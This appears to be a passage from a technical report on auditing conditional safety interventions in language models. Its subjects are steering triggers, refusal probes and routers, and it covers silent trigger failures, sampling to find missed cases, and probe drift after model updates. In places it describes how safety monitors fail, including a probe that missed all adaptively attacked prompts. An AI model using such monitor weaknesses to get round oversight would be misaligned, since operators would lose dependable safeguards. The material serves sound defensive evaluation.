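The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If the unmodified model already refuses most blunt requests, a trigger that catches only those will make a good intervention look useless. Evaluators should therefore use the always-on responses to report e separately for the inputs the trigger caught and those it missed.

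### From results to a diagnosis

In this table, "helps" means a better score than the unmodified model on inputs that need the intervention.

| Result | Likely diagnosis | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Recall is near zero, but always-on helps | Silent trigger | Compare the detector's scores with the threshold |
| Recall is high, but always-on does not help | Ineffective intervention | Change the vector, layer or strength |
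| Recall is near zero, and always-on does not help | Both have failed | Find an intervention that works, then fix the trigger |
| Recall is high and always-on helps, but the triggered run does not | A fault in applying the intervention, or a trigger that catches only cases the intervention can't improve | Compare triggered and always-on responses on the same inputs |
| The triggered run scores no better than random firing | The trigger does not select useful cases | Refit the detector or change its labels |
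| The triggered run helps, but the score on all traffic falls | Too many false positives for this traffic and these weights | Try a stricter threshold and review the weights |
| The triggered run matches always-on for every kind of input | The trigger fires on nearly everything | Measure the false-positive rate |

A triggered run looks the same in the first and third cases because the model responds to the inputs that matter as if it had no intervention. Only an always-on run can distinguish them. In Xun's case, it showed that the steering was too weak even without the trigger. An always-on run can also show no benefit because the unmodified model already does well, so the test should include enough inputs on which that model fails.

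### Triggered analysis

Web companies have a similar problem when they test a feature that few users encounter. They randomly assign users to a version with or without the feature. If the feature appears in 1% of sessions, chance differences in the other 99% can hide its effect. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes how Microsoft handled this problem for the Bing search engine.

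*Triggered analysis* compares only the cases where a feature appeared with those where it would have appeared if enabled. To identify the second group, the version without the feature must still record when the feature's conditions were met. For a language model, this means running the detector in the no-intervention arm and logging every decision without acting on it.

The next step scales the effect back to everyone:

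effect on all users = effect on triggered users × (triggered users / all users)

With the earlier figures for rare harmful requests, the trigger fires on 2.18% of inputs and changes the score on those by an average of −0.0256. Multiplying the two gives −0.0006, the same net change as before. If all inputs are equally noisy, this estimate has 2.18% of the variance of one that analyses every input, so the evaluator needs about one forty-sixth of the data for the same precision.

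The simple scaling works for totals, such as searches per user, but can fail for averages calculated separately for each user. Deng and Hu give an example with two users. One has two sessions and saves 100 milliseconds in one of them, an average of 50 per session. The other has ten sessions and saves 20 milliseconds in one, an average of 2 per session. The true average over the two users is 26 milliseconds, but multiplying the average saving in triggered sessions (60) by the average share of sessions triggered (0.3) gives 18. An evaluator who scores a chatbot by user or by conversation should therefore scale each user's or conversation's effect before averaging.

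The method also assumes that the feature has no effect in sessions where it did not appear. Deng and Hu checked this by comparing the untriggered sessions in the two groups. In three Bing experiments, the p-values were 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55, so they found no evidence of an effect, though they note that this can't prove there was none. A deterministic language model allows a stricter check, because its responses with and without the intervention should be identical wherever the trigger stayed off, and a single difference reveals a fault.

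In a conversation, one firing of the trigger can affect later turns. Deng and Hu account for lasting effects by analyzing everything a user does after the first trigger. For a chatbot, the equivalent is analyzing the rest of the conversation, including turns on which the trigger stayed off.

Triggered analysis can't detect a silent trigger by itself. If the trigger never fires, there are no triggered cases to analyse, and the untriggered cases pass the check because they show no difference, even though they include the harmful requests the trigger missed. The evaluator also needs a labelled set of inputs that should set off the trigger, and a count of how many do.

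Later work adds two refinements. Deng, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, address experiments that log triggered cases in only one of the two groups. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* counts a case as triggered when the two versions produce different outputs. Finding every such case requires running both versions on every input, so the paper proposes checking a sample. Counting both the trigger's firings and the changed outputs is useful for steering. If the trigger fires 500 times and only 20 responses change, the intervention is probably too weak, or the model was already responding as intended.

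### A benchmark with the trigger left out

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test steering at one fixed strength, which they choose on separate calibration data. They apply three checks in order:

- *Control:* steering must make the target answer likely enough, improve on the unmodified model by a set amount and have a fairly consistent effect across inputs.
- *Utility:* accuracy on general tests may fall by no more than 2 points.
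- *Robustness:* in the worst of six altered conditions, such as translated or encoded prompts, the target answer must keep at least 80% of its original probability.

The table shows refusal results for two steering methods on four models. CAA (contrastive activation addition) averages the differences between paired examples, and ITI (inference-time intervention) uses the direction of a linear classifier. Ding and colleagues report every check for every method, so a method can fail the first check and still pass a later one.

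| Model and method | Probability of target answer, unmodified | Probability, steered | General accuracy, change in points | Lowest share retained | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% | Utility |
| Llama 2 7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% | None |
| Llama 2 13B, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% | Utility |
| Llama 2 13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% | None |
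| Qwen 2.5 7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% | Utility |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% | None |
| Gemma 7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% | Utility, robustness |
| Gemma 7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% | None |

All eight combinations failed the control check, but steering can fail this check and still have an effect. In Gemma, ITI raised the share of questions on which the model chose the target answer from 32% to 74%. This combination failed because the target answer's average probability stayed below the required 0.70 and because the effect varied too much between inputs. The Llama and Qwen combinations failed partly because they improved the probability by less than the required 0.15.

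The only pass on robustness, Gemma's, is also less impressive than it looks. With prompts encoded in base64, the target answer's probability under CAA was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama 2 7B, about the same as guessing between two options. Gemma passed because its probability had been only 0.58 to begin with, so the drop was smaller. The measure also does not compare steered and unmodified models on the same encoded prompts, so a low result could mean either that the steering stopped working or that the model couldn't read the question.

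FaithSteer-BENCH does not record firing, because it has no trigger and steers every input. Its runs are in effect always-on arms, which can help an evaluator estimate e and c but not recall or the false-positive rate. Under the same checks, a conditional system whose trigger never fired would fail on control, because nothing improved, and pass on utility, because nothing got worse. CAA has the same two results on all four models, although it acted on every input.

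## A trigger that passed calibration and never fired where it was needed

Xun's *Located but Not Releasable* (August 2026) documents a silent trigger failure from start to finish. Xun built a detector and a steering intervention for a very small transformer and fixed the pass marks before collecting the test data. The combined system gave exactly the same answers as the unmodified model on its intended inputs, and Xun at first blamed the intervention.

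### Why the model needed correcting

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, July 2026) trained a model on questions about cause and effect in small artificial worlds, each a set of variables linked by equations. The model reads a few records from a world and predicts the value of one variable, Y, if someone sets another variable, X, to a chosen value. It has 25.7 million parameters, roughly one three-hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and works in a code of 41 symbols instead of ordinary language.

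Observational and experimental records can disagree. For example, if sicker patients take higher doses of a drug, high doses will go with poor recovery even when the drug helps. The main test worlds have this structure, with a hidden variable in place of sickness, so a model that copies the observed pattern gets the direction of the effect wrong.

The model got the direction right in 18 of 50 such worlds and reversed it in 19. A version trained only on experimental records got it right in 41. When Xun erased the observational records at test time, the first model's average response rose from −9% of the true effect to 56%. The model could evidently use the experimental records, but the observational ones interfered.

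The July study also tested the model on worlds adapted from CLadder, a public benchmark of causal questions, and found another fault. X had raised Y in every training world, and the model had learned to predict a rise almost regardless of the evidence. In 50 CLadder worlds where X and Y share a common cause, X lowers Y in 27, and the model predicted a rise in 25 of those. A fitted line summarises the errors:

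predicted effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a slope of a = 1 and an intercept of b = 0. The August study measured a = 0.824 and b = 0.382, so when X really lowers Y by 0.2, the line gives a predicted rise of about 0.22. Xun aimed to bring b down to 0.08 or less on these 50 target worlds.

### Copying activations from a better run

To find where the suppression happens, Xun ran questions twice, once with the observational records and once with zeros in their place. Xun then copied hidden states from the second run into the first at one site and measured how far the answer moved:

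share restored = (slope after copying − slope with records) / (slope with zeros − slope with records)

The slope is how strongly the model's answer for Y responds to X. If the slope is −0.2 with the records, 0.6 with zeros and 0.51 after copying, the share restored is 0.71/0.8, or 89%. The share restored at the best site was also 89%.

That figure covers only the 48 of 608 worlds (8%) that qualified for the test. Copying states at the positions of the observational records also nearly deletes those records for all later layers. In the July study, copying these states restored nearly all of the response from the first layer onwards and none at the last layer, after which no position can affect another. The experiment shows that the misleading information passes through these positions, but copying the states isn't a usable intervention because they come from a run in which Xun had already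 removed the misleading records.

### Forty worlds for calibration

Xun's detector compresses the hidden states at the chosen site to eight numbers with principal component analysis and feeds these to a logistic regression, which returns a score between 0 and 1. A world counted as needing the intervention if the denominator in the formula above was more than 0.05, meaning that zeroing the records would noticeably raise the slope. Nine of the 40 calibration worlds met this condition. Xun split the 40 into groups of 24, 8 and 8, repeated the procedure with three random seeds, and locked the thresholds at 0.699, 0.728 and 0.737.

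In validation, the trigger had no false positives and a recall of 0.5. Xun calls the calibration metrics perfect, which is too strong for a trigger that missed half of its targets. Both figures also come from very few worlds. A random group of eight would contain about two positives, so a recall of 0.5 may mean one out of two. Zero false positives in at most eight worlds is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, and confirming that the rate was within the study's 2% limit would have taken 149 independent worlds. The regression had nine numbers to fit and probably only about five positive examples.

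The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the calibration. According to the abstract, the detector fired on none of the out-of-distribution calibration worlds, those unlike the model's training data. According to the main text, it fired on none of the in-distribution worlds and on half of the out-of-distribution ones. The main text is more detailed and probably more reliable, but if the abstract is right, the trigger had already failed during calibration to fire on the kind of input it was meant to detect.

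Xun acknowledges that the calibration set contained no worlds like those in the final test. The set may have been drawn from the July study's mixed collection of 45 CLadder worlds, five from each of nine families, with the five that had the target structure left out. That would give exactly 40 worlds, the size of the calibration set.

### Results on new worlds

Xun set five criteria for the complete system. "Ordinary worlds" here are held-out worlds like those in the model's training data.

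| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset b on target worlds | at most 0.08 | 0.382 | failed |
| Change in slope a on target worlds | at most 0.10 | 0.0 | passed |
| Falls predicted as rises | at most 14 of 27 | 25 of 27 | failed |
| Loss of slope on ordinary worlds | at most 0.05 | 0.004 | passed |
| Firing rate on ordinary worlds | at most 2% | 6.9% to 7.3% | failed |

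(The second and third criteria each had a further condition. The system met the one on correlation in worlds with positive effects and failed the one on statistical significance.)

A separate diagnostic count showed that the trigger had fired on none of the 2,400 answers from the target worlds and only where Xun did not want it to.

According to Xun, the detector had learned to recognise worlds that resembled the unusual ones in the calibration set, rather than worlds that needed the intervention. This is plausible, but no experiment tests it. With so few positive examples, the detector may simply have learned an accidental feature of those worlds.

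### The first reading of the failure

Xun first logged that the injection "perturbs behavior without benefit". The records of individual answers then showed that nothing had been injected on the target worlds, so the 25 wrong predictions were the unmodified model's errors. Xun corrected the log and described the mistake in the paper.

The headline results hinted that the trigger had not fired. The slope had changed by exactly 0.0, and the test comparing wrong predictions before and after had no valid p-value because no world had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Even a useless injection would probably have altered a few answers. But a reader looking for a significant improvement can easily mistake no change at all for an ordinary negative result.

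The misreading could have wasted a lot of time. A developer who thinks the steering vector is too weak will try a stronger one or a different layer, but neither change can affect an answer while the trigger stays off.

### Removing the trigger

To find out whether the intervention would have worked, Xun registered an additional always-on run before collecting its data.

The always-on run also replaced the fixed steering direction with one computed separately for each input. Xun included a fixed direction for comparison, and the average difference was less than 0.03, so the change in steering direction doesn't explain the result.

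| Strength | Offset b | Slope a | True effect at which the line predicts zero (−b/a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 | −0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.572 | −0.46 |

At full strength, the offset had moved 39% of the way to its target. The last column, calculated from Xun's figures, shows that this overstates the benefit. The intervention shrank the offset and the slope by almost the same proportion, so the model's predictions mostly shrank rather than becoming more accurate. The fitted line still predicts a rise whenever X lowers Y by less than 0.46. The model still predicted rises for 21 of the 27 falls, down from 25. If the offset and slope kept shrinking together, the slope would be down to about 0.17 by the time the offset reached 0.08, and the model would hardly respond to the true effect.

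The 0.08 target may also have been out of reach because even a model free of the suppression could miss it. In the July study, the version trained only on experimental records still had an offset of 0.233 on the same 50 worlds (95% interval 0.195 to 0.269). Retraining with effects in both directions left the offset at about 0.21.

Xun concludes that no linear direction at this site, fixed or adaptive, can restore the behaviour. The results support only the narrower conclusion that the directions tested did not correct the model's answers. The always-on run took about nine minutes of GPU time, so there was little reason to leave it out of the original plan.

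### What the usual metrics can hide

Xun warns that standard held-out metrics will not catch this kind of failure unless someone audits the trigger itself. In this study, three of the five headline criteria failed, so it was clear that the system did not work, but the metrics did not show why. One criterion measured the firing rate, but only on worlds where the trigger should have stayed off. No criterion set a minimum firing rate for the target worlds.

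The warning applies more fully when the unmodified system already scores well. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained routers to choose the cheapest adequate model from four sizes of Gemma 4. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of test questions. All three routers reached 79.3% to 79.4% accuracy by sending almost every question to the smallest model. Recall was zero for each larger model, except that one router caught 3.6% of the questions meant for the second largest. Of the 3,000 test questions, 621 went to too small a model and one went to too large a model.

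A router trained on random numbers instead of features of the question was just as accurate, so the accuracy figure is little evidence that the original router learned anything from those features. Garg and Sagtani then gave the rarer classes more weight. Recall for the larger models rose to between 9% and 55%, which they take as evidence that the task is learnable. But recall averaged over all four models was 31%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

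A router can also stay inactive because of how its training labels combine. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) studied a router that selects which layers a model skips or repeats for each question. In the main setup, the router's first choice was always to run the model as normal, and accuracy exactly matched the unmodified model's in all 90 combinations of model, difficulty and search run.

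This happened even though only 2% to 7% of the training examples left the model unchanged. Most examples altered a few layers, but which layers varied between examples, so "run as normal" was the most common label for individual layers, at 80% to 90%. A router that predicts the most common label for each layer will therefore change nothing.

Westerhoff and colleagues also applied one fixed change to every question, which serves as an always-on arm. In Qwen3 32B, on the second-hardest set of maths problems, it raised accuracy from 16.6% to 33.5%. The change helped the model finish its answer within a 50-token limit rather than reason better. In Qwen3 8B, on the easiest set, accuracy was 48.2% with and without the change. The routers looked equally inactive in both models, but applying this change would have helped only in the larger one.

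### Counting firings on the target inputs

Xun recommends that anyone who builds a triggered system report, as a main result, how often the trigger fires on the target distribution. *REACT* (2026), a study of steering a model's written reasoning, lists the share of cases sent to the steering branch beside the results for the unmodified, steered and triggered versions. Tsatsos advises people who deploy a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false-positive rate on their own data, but a trigger that never fires would pass that check.

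The trigger never fired on Xun's 2,400 answers, which come from 50 worlds with 48 answers each. If the answers were independent, this would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on recall. Counting by world raises the bound to about 6%, which is still far too low for a useful trigger.

The 6% figure assumes that all 50 worlds needed the intervention, but by the label used for calibration, some may not have. Nine of the 40 calibration worlds were positive by that label, as were 11 of 50 worlds in an early stage of the study. If the target worlds were similar, only about 11 were positive in the sense the detector was trained on, and zero firings in 11 worlds would be consistent with a recall of up to 24%. The detector would then have failed partly because its label didn't match what Xun wanted it to detect.

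The false positive rate is uncertain for the same reason. With one seed, the trigger fired on 44 of 640 answers from 40 ordinary worlds. These could all have come from three worlds, and 3 in 40 has a 95% interval from about 2% to 20%. The always-on run showed no loss of slope on ordinary worlds, so the unnecessary firings probably did little damage, although Xun describes the intervention as harmful there.

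### What carries over to larger models

A trigger that doesn't fire leaves a model's answers unchanged whatever the model's size, so Xun's misreading is equally possible in selective steering, refusal or tool routing. Measuring how often it happens would take more than a single-author study of one tiny model on synthetic questions.

In selective steering, a mismatch between calibration and use can also make the trigger fire too often. Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tried to steer models towards logically valid answers. Their trigger compared each token's hidden state with labelled reference examples and applied steering if the nearest examples indicated a need for it. It separated the references with a score of 0.88, but fired on 98% of tokens in the task. The references were short concluding sentences, which looked different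 from the task text.

The conditional system had thus become plain steering, and it reduced the probability margin in favour of the valid option from 3.96 to 0.74 in Qwen3 8B and from 4.87 to 4.00 in Llama 2 7B. Cho and Kweon then built a test in which the references and the task came from the same distribution. On this test, removing a direction for how believable a statement sounds raised Qwen's accuracy from 97.5% to 100%. That is one more correct answer out of 40, so it's weak evidence that matching the data solves the problem.

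The closest parallel to Xun's result comes from work on refusal. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that, at its deployed threshold, blocked most plain harmful prompts but none of the adaptively attacked ones. It also flagged about a quarter of the benchmark's benign prompts, far more than its calibration target. An attacker caused these misses, whereas Xun's detector failed without one. Together with the near-zero recall that Wang and colleagues found on new datasets, this shows that refusal detectors in larger models can stop firing on the prompts they are meant to catch.

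Nobody has yet shown the rest of Xun's sequence as fully in a large model. In that sequence, a refusal vector is first blamed for a failure caused by a trigger that stayed off, and trigger counts and an always-on run then distinguish the two faults. The conflicting results for CAST in *AlphaSteer* and *AdaSteer* could include such a case.

The evidence is thinnest for tool routing, where a trigger decides whether a model should call a search engine, calculator or other program. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a task needs a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on held-out tasks, across six models. These figures don't show how often a trigger with a fixed threshold would fire on new kinds of tasks. The same question is open for many routers that choose between models. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*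 (2026) calls the lack of tests under changed inputs a gap in how researchers evaluate these routers.

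## Auditing the trigger on real traffic and after model updates

Operators can partly fill that gap because they have the real traffic that researchers lack. To audit a trigger, the operator first runs it on this traffic and logs its decisions without acting on them. The operator then labels samples of the logged requests, inserts some requests that should activate the trigger, and repeats the checks that take less work whenever the model changes.

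### Running the trigger without acting on it

In this shadow mode, no user suffers from a false positive, and the operator gets a set of unmodified responses for later comparison. For each request, the log should contain:

- the detector's score and the current threshold
- the trigger's decision
- whether the system applied the intervention
- the versions of the model, the detector and the chat template
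- the length, number of turns, language and product

With the scores, the operator can work out the firing rate at any other threshold. The decision and the intervention need separate entries because either can go wrong without the other. The entry for the intervention should always be "no" in shadow mode and should match the decision after launch. The operator could then quickly spot a case like Xun's, in which the intervention never ran on the target inputs.

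The last group of entries lets the operator compare kinds of traffic. Kramár and colleagues measured false positives separately on ordinary short prompts, short prompts that resemble attacks, conversations that resemble attacks, and very long prompts from random traffic. A low overall rate can hide a high rate for one kind of traffic. If 1% of requests are very long, and a trigger fires on 20% of those but only 0.1% of the others, its overall firing rate is about 0.3%.

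Shadow mode doesn't show how people react to the intervention. After a real refusal, some users give up and others rephrase, which may set the trigger off again. The operator should therefore compare the trigger's firing rate before and after launch.

### Firing rates in production

Few companies publish firing rates from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their shadow test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The full system flagged 0.05% of requests, but its first stage, a linear probe, passed about 5.5% to a second classifier. The system flagged about one in 110 of the requests the probe passed on. An operator of such a system should track both rates, because a fault in the first stage may barely change the final flag rate.

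Their earlier systems show how much a refusal rate can differ between a public dataset and production. Two of them had thresholds that gave a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. In production, one refused 0.073% of requests and the other 0.038%. Both differences favored users, since fewer requests were refused than expected, but they varied in size, so an operator couldn't have corrected for them in advance.

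Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first system of this kind raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refused conversations. Cunningham and colleagues present their 0.05% as an improvement on this figure, but they counted requests rather than conversations, and a conversation can contain many requests. Their version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in production, so the new design probably accounts for only a small part of the drop.

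None of these rates shows how many harmful requests the triggers missed.

### Finding the cases the trigger missed

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 need the intervention, and its trigger has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The trigger fires on 10,490 requests, 500 of them correctly. A labelled sample of 1,000 firings would include about 48 correct ones, which is enough for a fair estimate of the trigger's precision.

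The 500 missed cases are much harder to find, because they are among 989,510 requests where the trigger did not fire. A random sample of 2,000 of those requests would contain about one missed case on average. About 36% of such samples would contain none, and the operator might then conclude that the trigger misses nothing.

Social media companies face the same problem when they estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. Meta bases its *prevalence metric* on samples of Facebook and Instagram content views that reviewers label by hand. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest takes daily samples that favour widely seen and high-risk content, then corrects the estimate for that bias.

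An auditor can divide the unflagged requests into bands by trigger score and sample the higher bands more heavily. Each miss found is then weighted by the number of requests in its band divided by the number labeled in that band. The table shows one way to allocate 2,000 labels, with an invented distribution of the 500 misses.

| Score band | Requests | Misses | Labels | Misses the sample should find | Requests per label |
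|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 9 | 33 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 150 | 600 | 1 | 150 |
| Low | 889,510 | 50 | 1,100 | 0.06 | 809 |

The sample should now contain about ten misses instead of one. The standard error of the estimated total falls from about 500 to 270. Achieving the same reduction by labeling more data would take more than three times as many labels.

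The low band gets the most labels because it contains so many requests, even though the auditor will probably find no misses there. Finding zero misses in 1,100 labels would still be compatible with about 2,400 missed cases in that band, by the same arithmetic that applies to zero firings, and recall could be as low as 15%. An auditor who skipped the low band could not put an upper limit on the misses there.

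This method works well only if the detector gives most of the missed cases fairly high scores, which it may not do in a silent trigger failure. If all 500 misses were in the low band, the sample in the table would have a 54% chance of finding none of them, which is worse than a random sample. Because the detector itself may be faulty, it is safer to form the bands for at least part of the sample with a different signal, such as a language model's judgement or user reports.

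According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest uses risk scores from its enforcement models to guide sampling, but never as labels or to exclude content. Correcting for the sampling also keeps the estimates comparable when the enforcement thresholds change.

How many labels such methods save depends on the score. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides cases into groups and, within each group, favours those the classifier is more likely to have got wrong. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, where the classifier erred on 1% of images, this was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a set of breast cancer cases, it did 1.65 times better than random sampling, but favouring likely errors without forming groups did slightly worse.

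Sampling by group can be especially helpful for estimating recall. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports a simulation in which drawing 60 cases from each of ten groups reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014.

Without a correction for uneven sampling, ten misses in 2,000 labels would look like a miss rate of 0.5%, ten times the true rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, avoids this problem by separating 1,227 messages sampled in proportion to traffic from 373 chosen because they seemed to need memory of earlier messages. Only the first group counts towards rates that describe the traffic.

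Labelling errors matter more when the cases are rare. A labeller who wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless requests as harmful would add about ten false misses in this sample, as many as the real ones. Experts should therefore review every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are few. They should also check some of the other labels for cases the labeller overlooked. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "golden set" of expert labels that Pinterest uses to test language models as labellers. Neither labellers nor experts should see the detector's score or decision.

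### Inserting known positives

The auditor can also send requests that should set off the trigger. These mainly test the code and settings that connect a user's request to the detector and the detector to the intervention. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in this infrastructure could let attacks through, and note that such bugs can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. They recommend testing the system end to end.

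Inserted requests should enter the system exactly as users' requests do. In shadow mode, the system should still apply the intervention to these requests, but to no others. The auditor tags them to keep them out of the traffic figures, then compares each run with a reference run of the same request on a copy of the system that is known to work. The first difference between the two runs suggests where the fault lies.

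| First difference from the reference run | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The score | Wrong model version, layer or chat template |
| The decision, although the score is the same | Wrong threshold, or a comparison in the wrong direction |
| The intervention, although the decision is the same | A broken connection between trigger and intervention |
| The response, although the system intervened | Wrong vector or strength, or ordinary randomness |

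The inserted test requests should arrive by every route users have, including uploaded files, search results, long conversations and each product. Sending a few every hour would quickly reveal an outage like the one that hit GPT-5's router on launch day. Some of the requests should be harmless, to catch a trigger that has begun to fire on everything.

Recall on inserted positives is a poor estimate of recall on real traffic, because the auditor chose the inserted requests. If the trigger catches 59 out of 59, its recall on similar requests is probably at least 95%. But if only 60% of the harmful requests in real traffic are similar, and the trigger catches 95% of those and 10% of the rest, its recall on real traffic is 61%. Adding misses from the labelled samples makes the inserted set more realistic, but it will still contain only kinds of request that somebody has already noticed.

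### How rarity changes the balance

An audit also shows how common harmful requests are, which affects whether a system is worth using. With conditional steering, Lee and colleagues raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate by 64 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 1.4 points on harmless ones. The table applies these figures to a million requests.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests newly refused | Harmless requests newly refused | Harmless per harmful |
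|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64,000 | 12,600 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 6,400 | 13,860 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 640 | 13,986 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 64 | 13,999 | 219 |

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the system newly refuses about 22 harmless requests for each harmful one. The two numbers are equal when about 2.1% of requests are harmful.

The ratio is approximate. The rise of 1.4 points comes from seven extra refusals among 500 harmless prompts, so the true rise could easily be half or twice as large. Real traffic also contains more requests that resemble harmful ones than a set of everyday tasks does. An operator can get a better figure by taking harmless requests that set off the trigger in shadow mode, answering them again with the intervention on, and counting the new refusals.

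This comparison needs a control, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random and, even with no intervention, may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured this effect in a model that controls simulated robots. When they reran failed attempts to hit a block with a hammer, 63.5% succeeded with a correction and 43.2% succeeded without one. Without the second figure, the correction would have seemed about three times as effective as it was.

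Sheng and colleagues also compared their system with a much simpler one that waited for a fixed time and then moved the arm back to an earlier position. The simpler system raised the success rate by 15.3 percentage points and the full system raised it by 13.5, but they detected no real difference between the two. An operator should test whether a simple rule, such as a list of keywords, would do as well as the detector.

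### When the model changes and the trigger does not

A detector that reads a model's hidden states depends on that model. Companies often update a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely to save money). If they keep the old detector and threshold, the detector reads hidden states that differ from those it was trained on.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal on two small open models, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of model update. Quantization alone lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, did so in about 43% of cases. The probes for private information degraded most and those for refusal least.

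A small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger drop in recall. For the high-stakes probes, AUROC fell by a median of 0.014, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. Duan recommends retesting the probe by default after fine-tuning.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured what happens when the threshold stays fixed, which the figures above don't show. They tested 16 updates of public models, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same prompts through the updated model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The table shows six of the cases.

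| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruct stage | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
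| Qwen 2 7B to Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

("Instruct" models have had training to follow instructions, and "base" models have not.)

In the first case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these figures imply because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases, so a check based on AUROC would have missed the problem. The last case is the most dangerous for a safety system because recall fell by half, but users would have noticed only that the system flagged fewer of their harmless requests.

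Predicting which updates will do this is hard. Eight of the nine cases in the first group of tests moved by a factor of two or more, compared with three of nine in the second. The first group consisted mostly of updates from base to instruct models, and the second of later updates. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

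Even a little fine-tuning can push a trigger's false-positive rate far above its target. When Shire and Kim trained Mistral 7B on safety data for 25 steps, the rate rose to 21 times its target at the worst layer. After 25 steps on Alpaca's everyday tasks, it rose to only 1.6 times its target at the worst layer. Longer training did not steadily increase the rate. Each result comes from a single training run.

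### How a shift in scores moves the false-positive rate

The reason lies in the shape of the score distribution. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Suppose an update raises the average score by δ standard deviations and multiplies the spread by k. The new false-positive rate is

F = 1 − Φ((2.33 − δ) / k)

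where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

With δ = 1.3 and an unchanged spread, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and F is 15%. That is about the size of the largest rise that Shire and Kim found. F also rises, to 6%, if the average stays the same but the spread grows by half.

A shift of one standard deviation in the other direction lowers the false-positive rate to 0.04%. If harmful prompts have the same spread and shift by the same amount, a recall of 74% before the update falls to 36%. These figures are close to those for the Mistral update from v0.1 to v0.2. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the overall firing rate would fall from about 1.07% to 0.08%.

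AUROC hardly changes, because harmful and harmless prompts keep their order if both move by the same amount.

Shire and Kim's *two-moment model* uses the same idea but doesn't assume a normal curve. It takes each harmless prompt's old score x and adjusts it for the new average and spread:

new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The fraction of adjusted scores above the threshold is a modelled false-positive rate.

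In the second group of updates, each tested at several layers, the modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of 63 cases. Using only the change in the average came this close in 73.0%. Many of these rates hardly moved, which made them easy to model. Among the 22 that did move, the figures were 77% for the model and 41% for the average alone. The model needs scores from the updated system, so it can only explain a change after the update, not predict it.

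### Checking the threshold and setting it again

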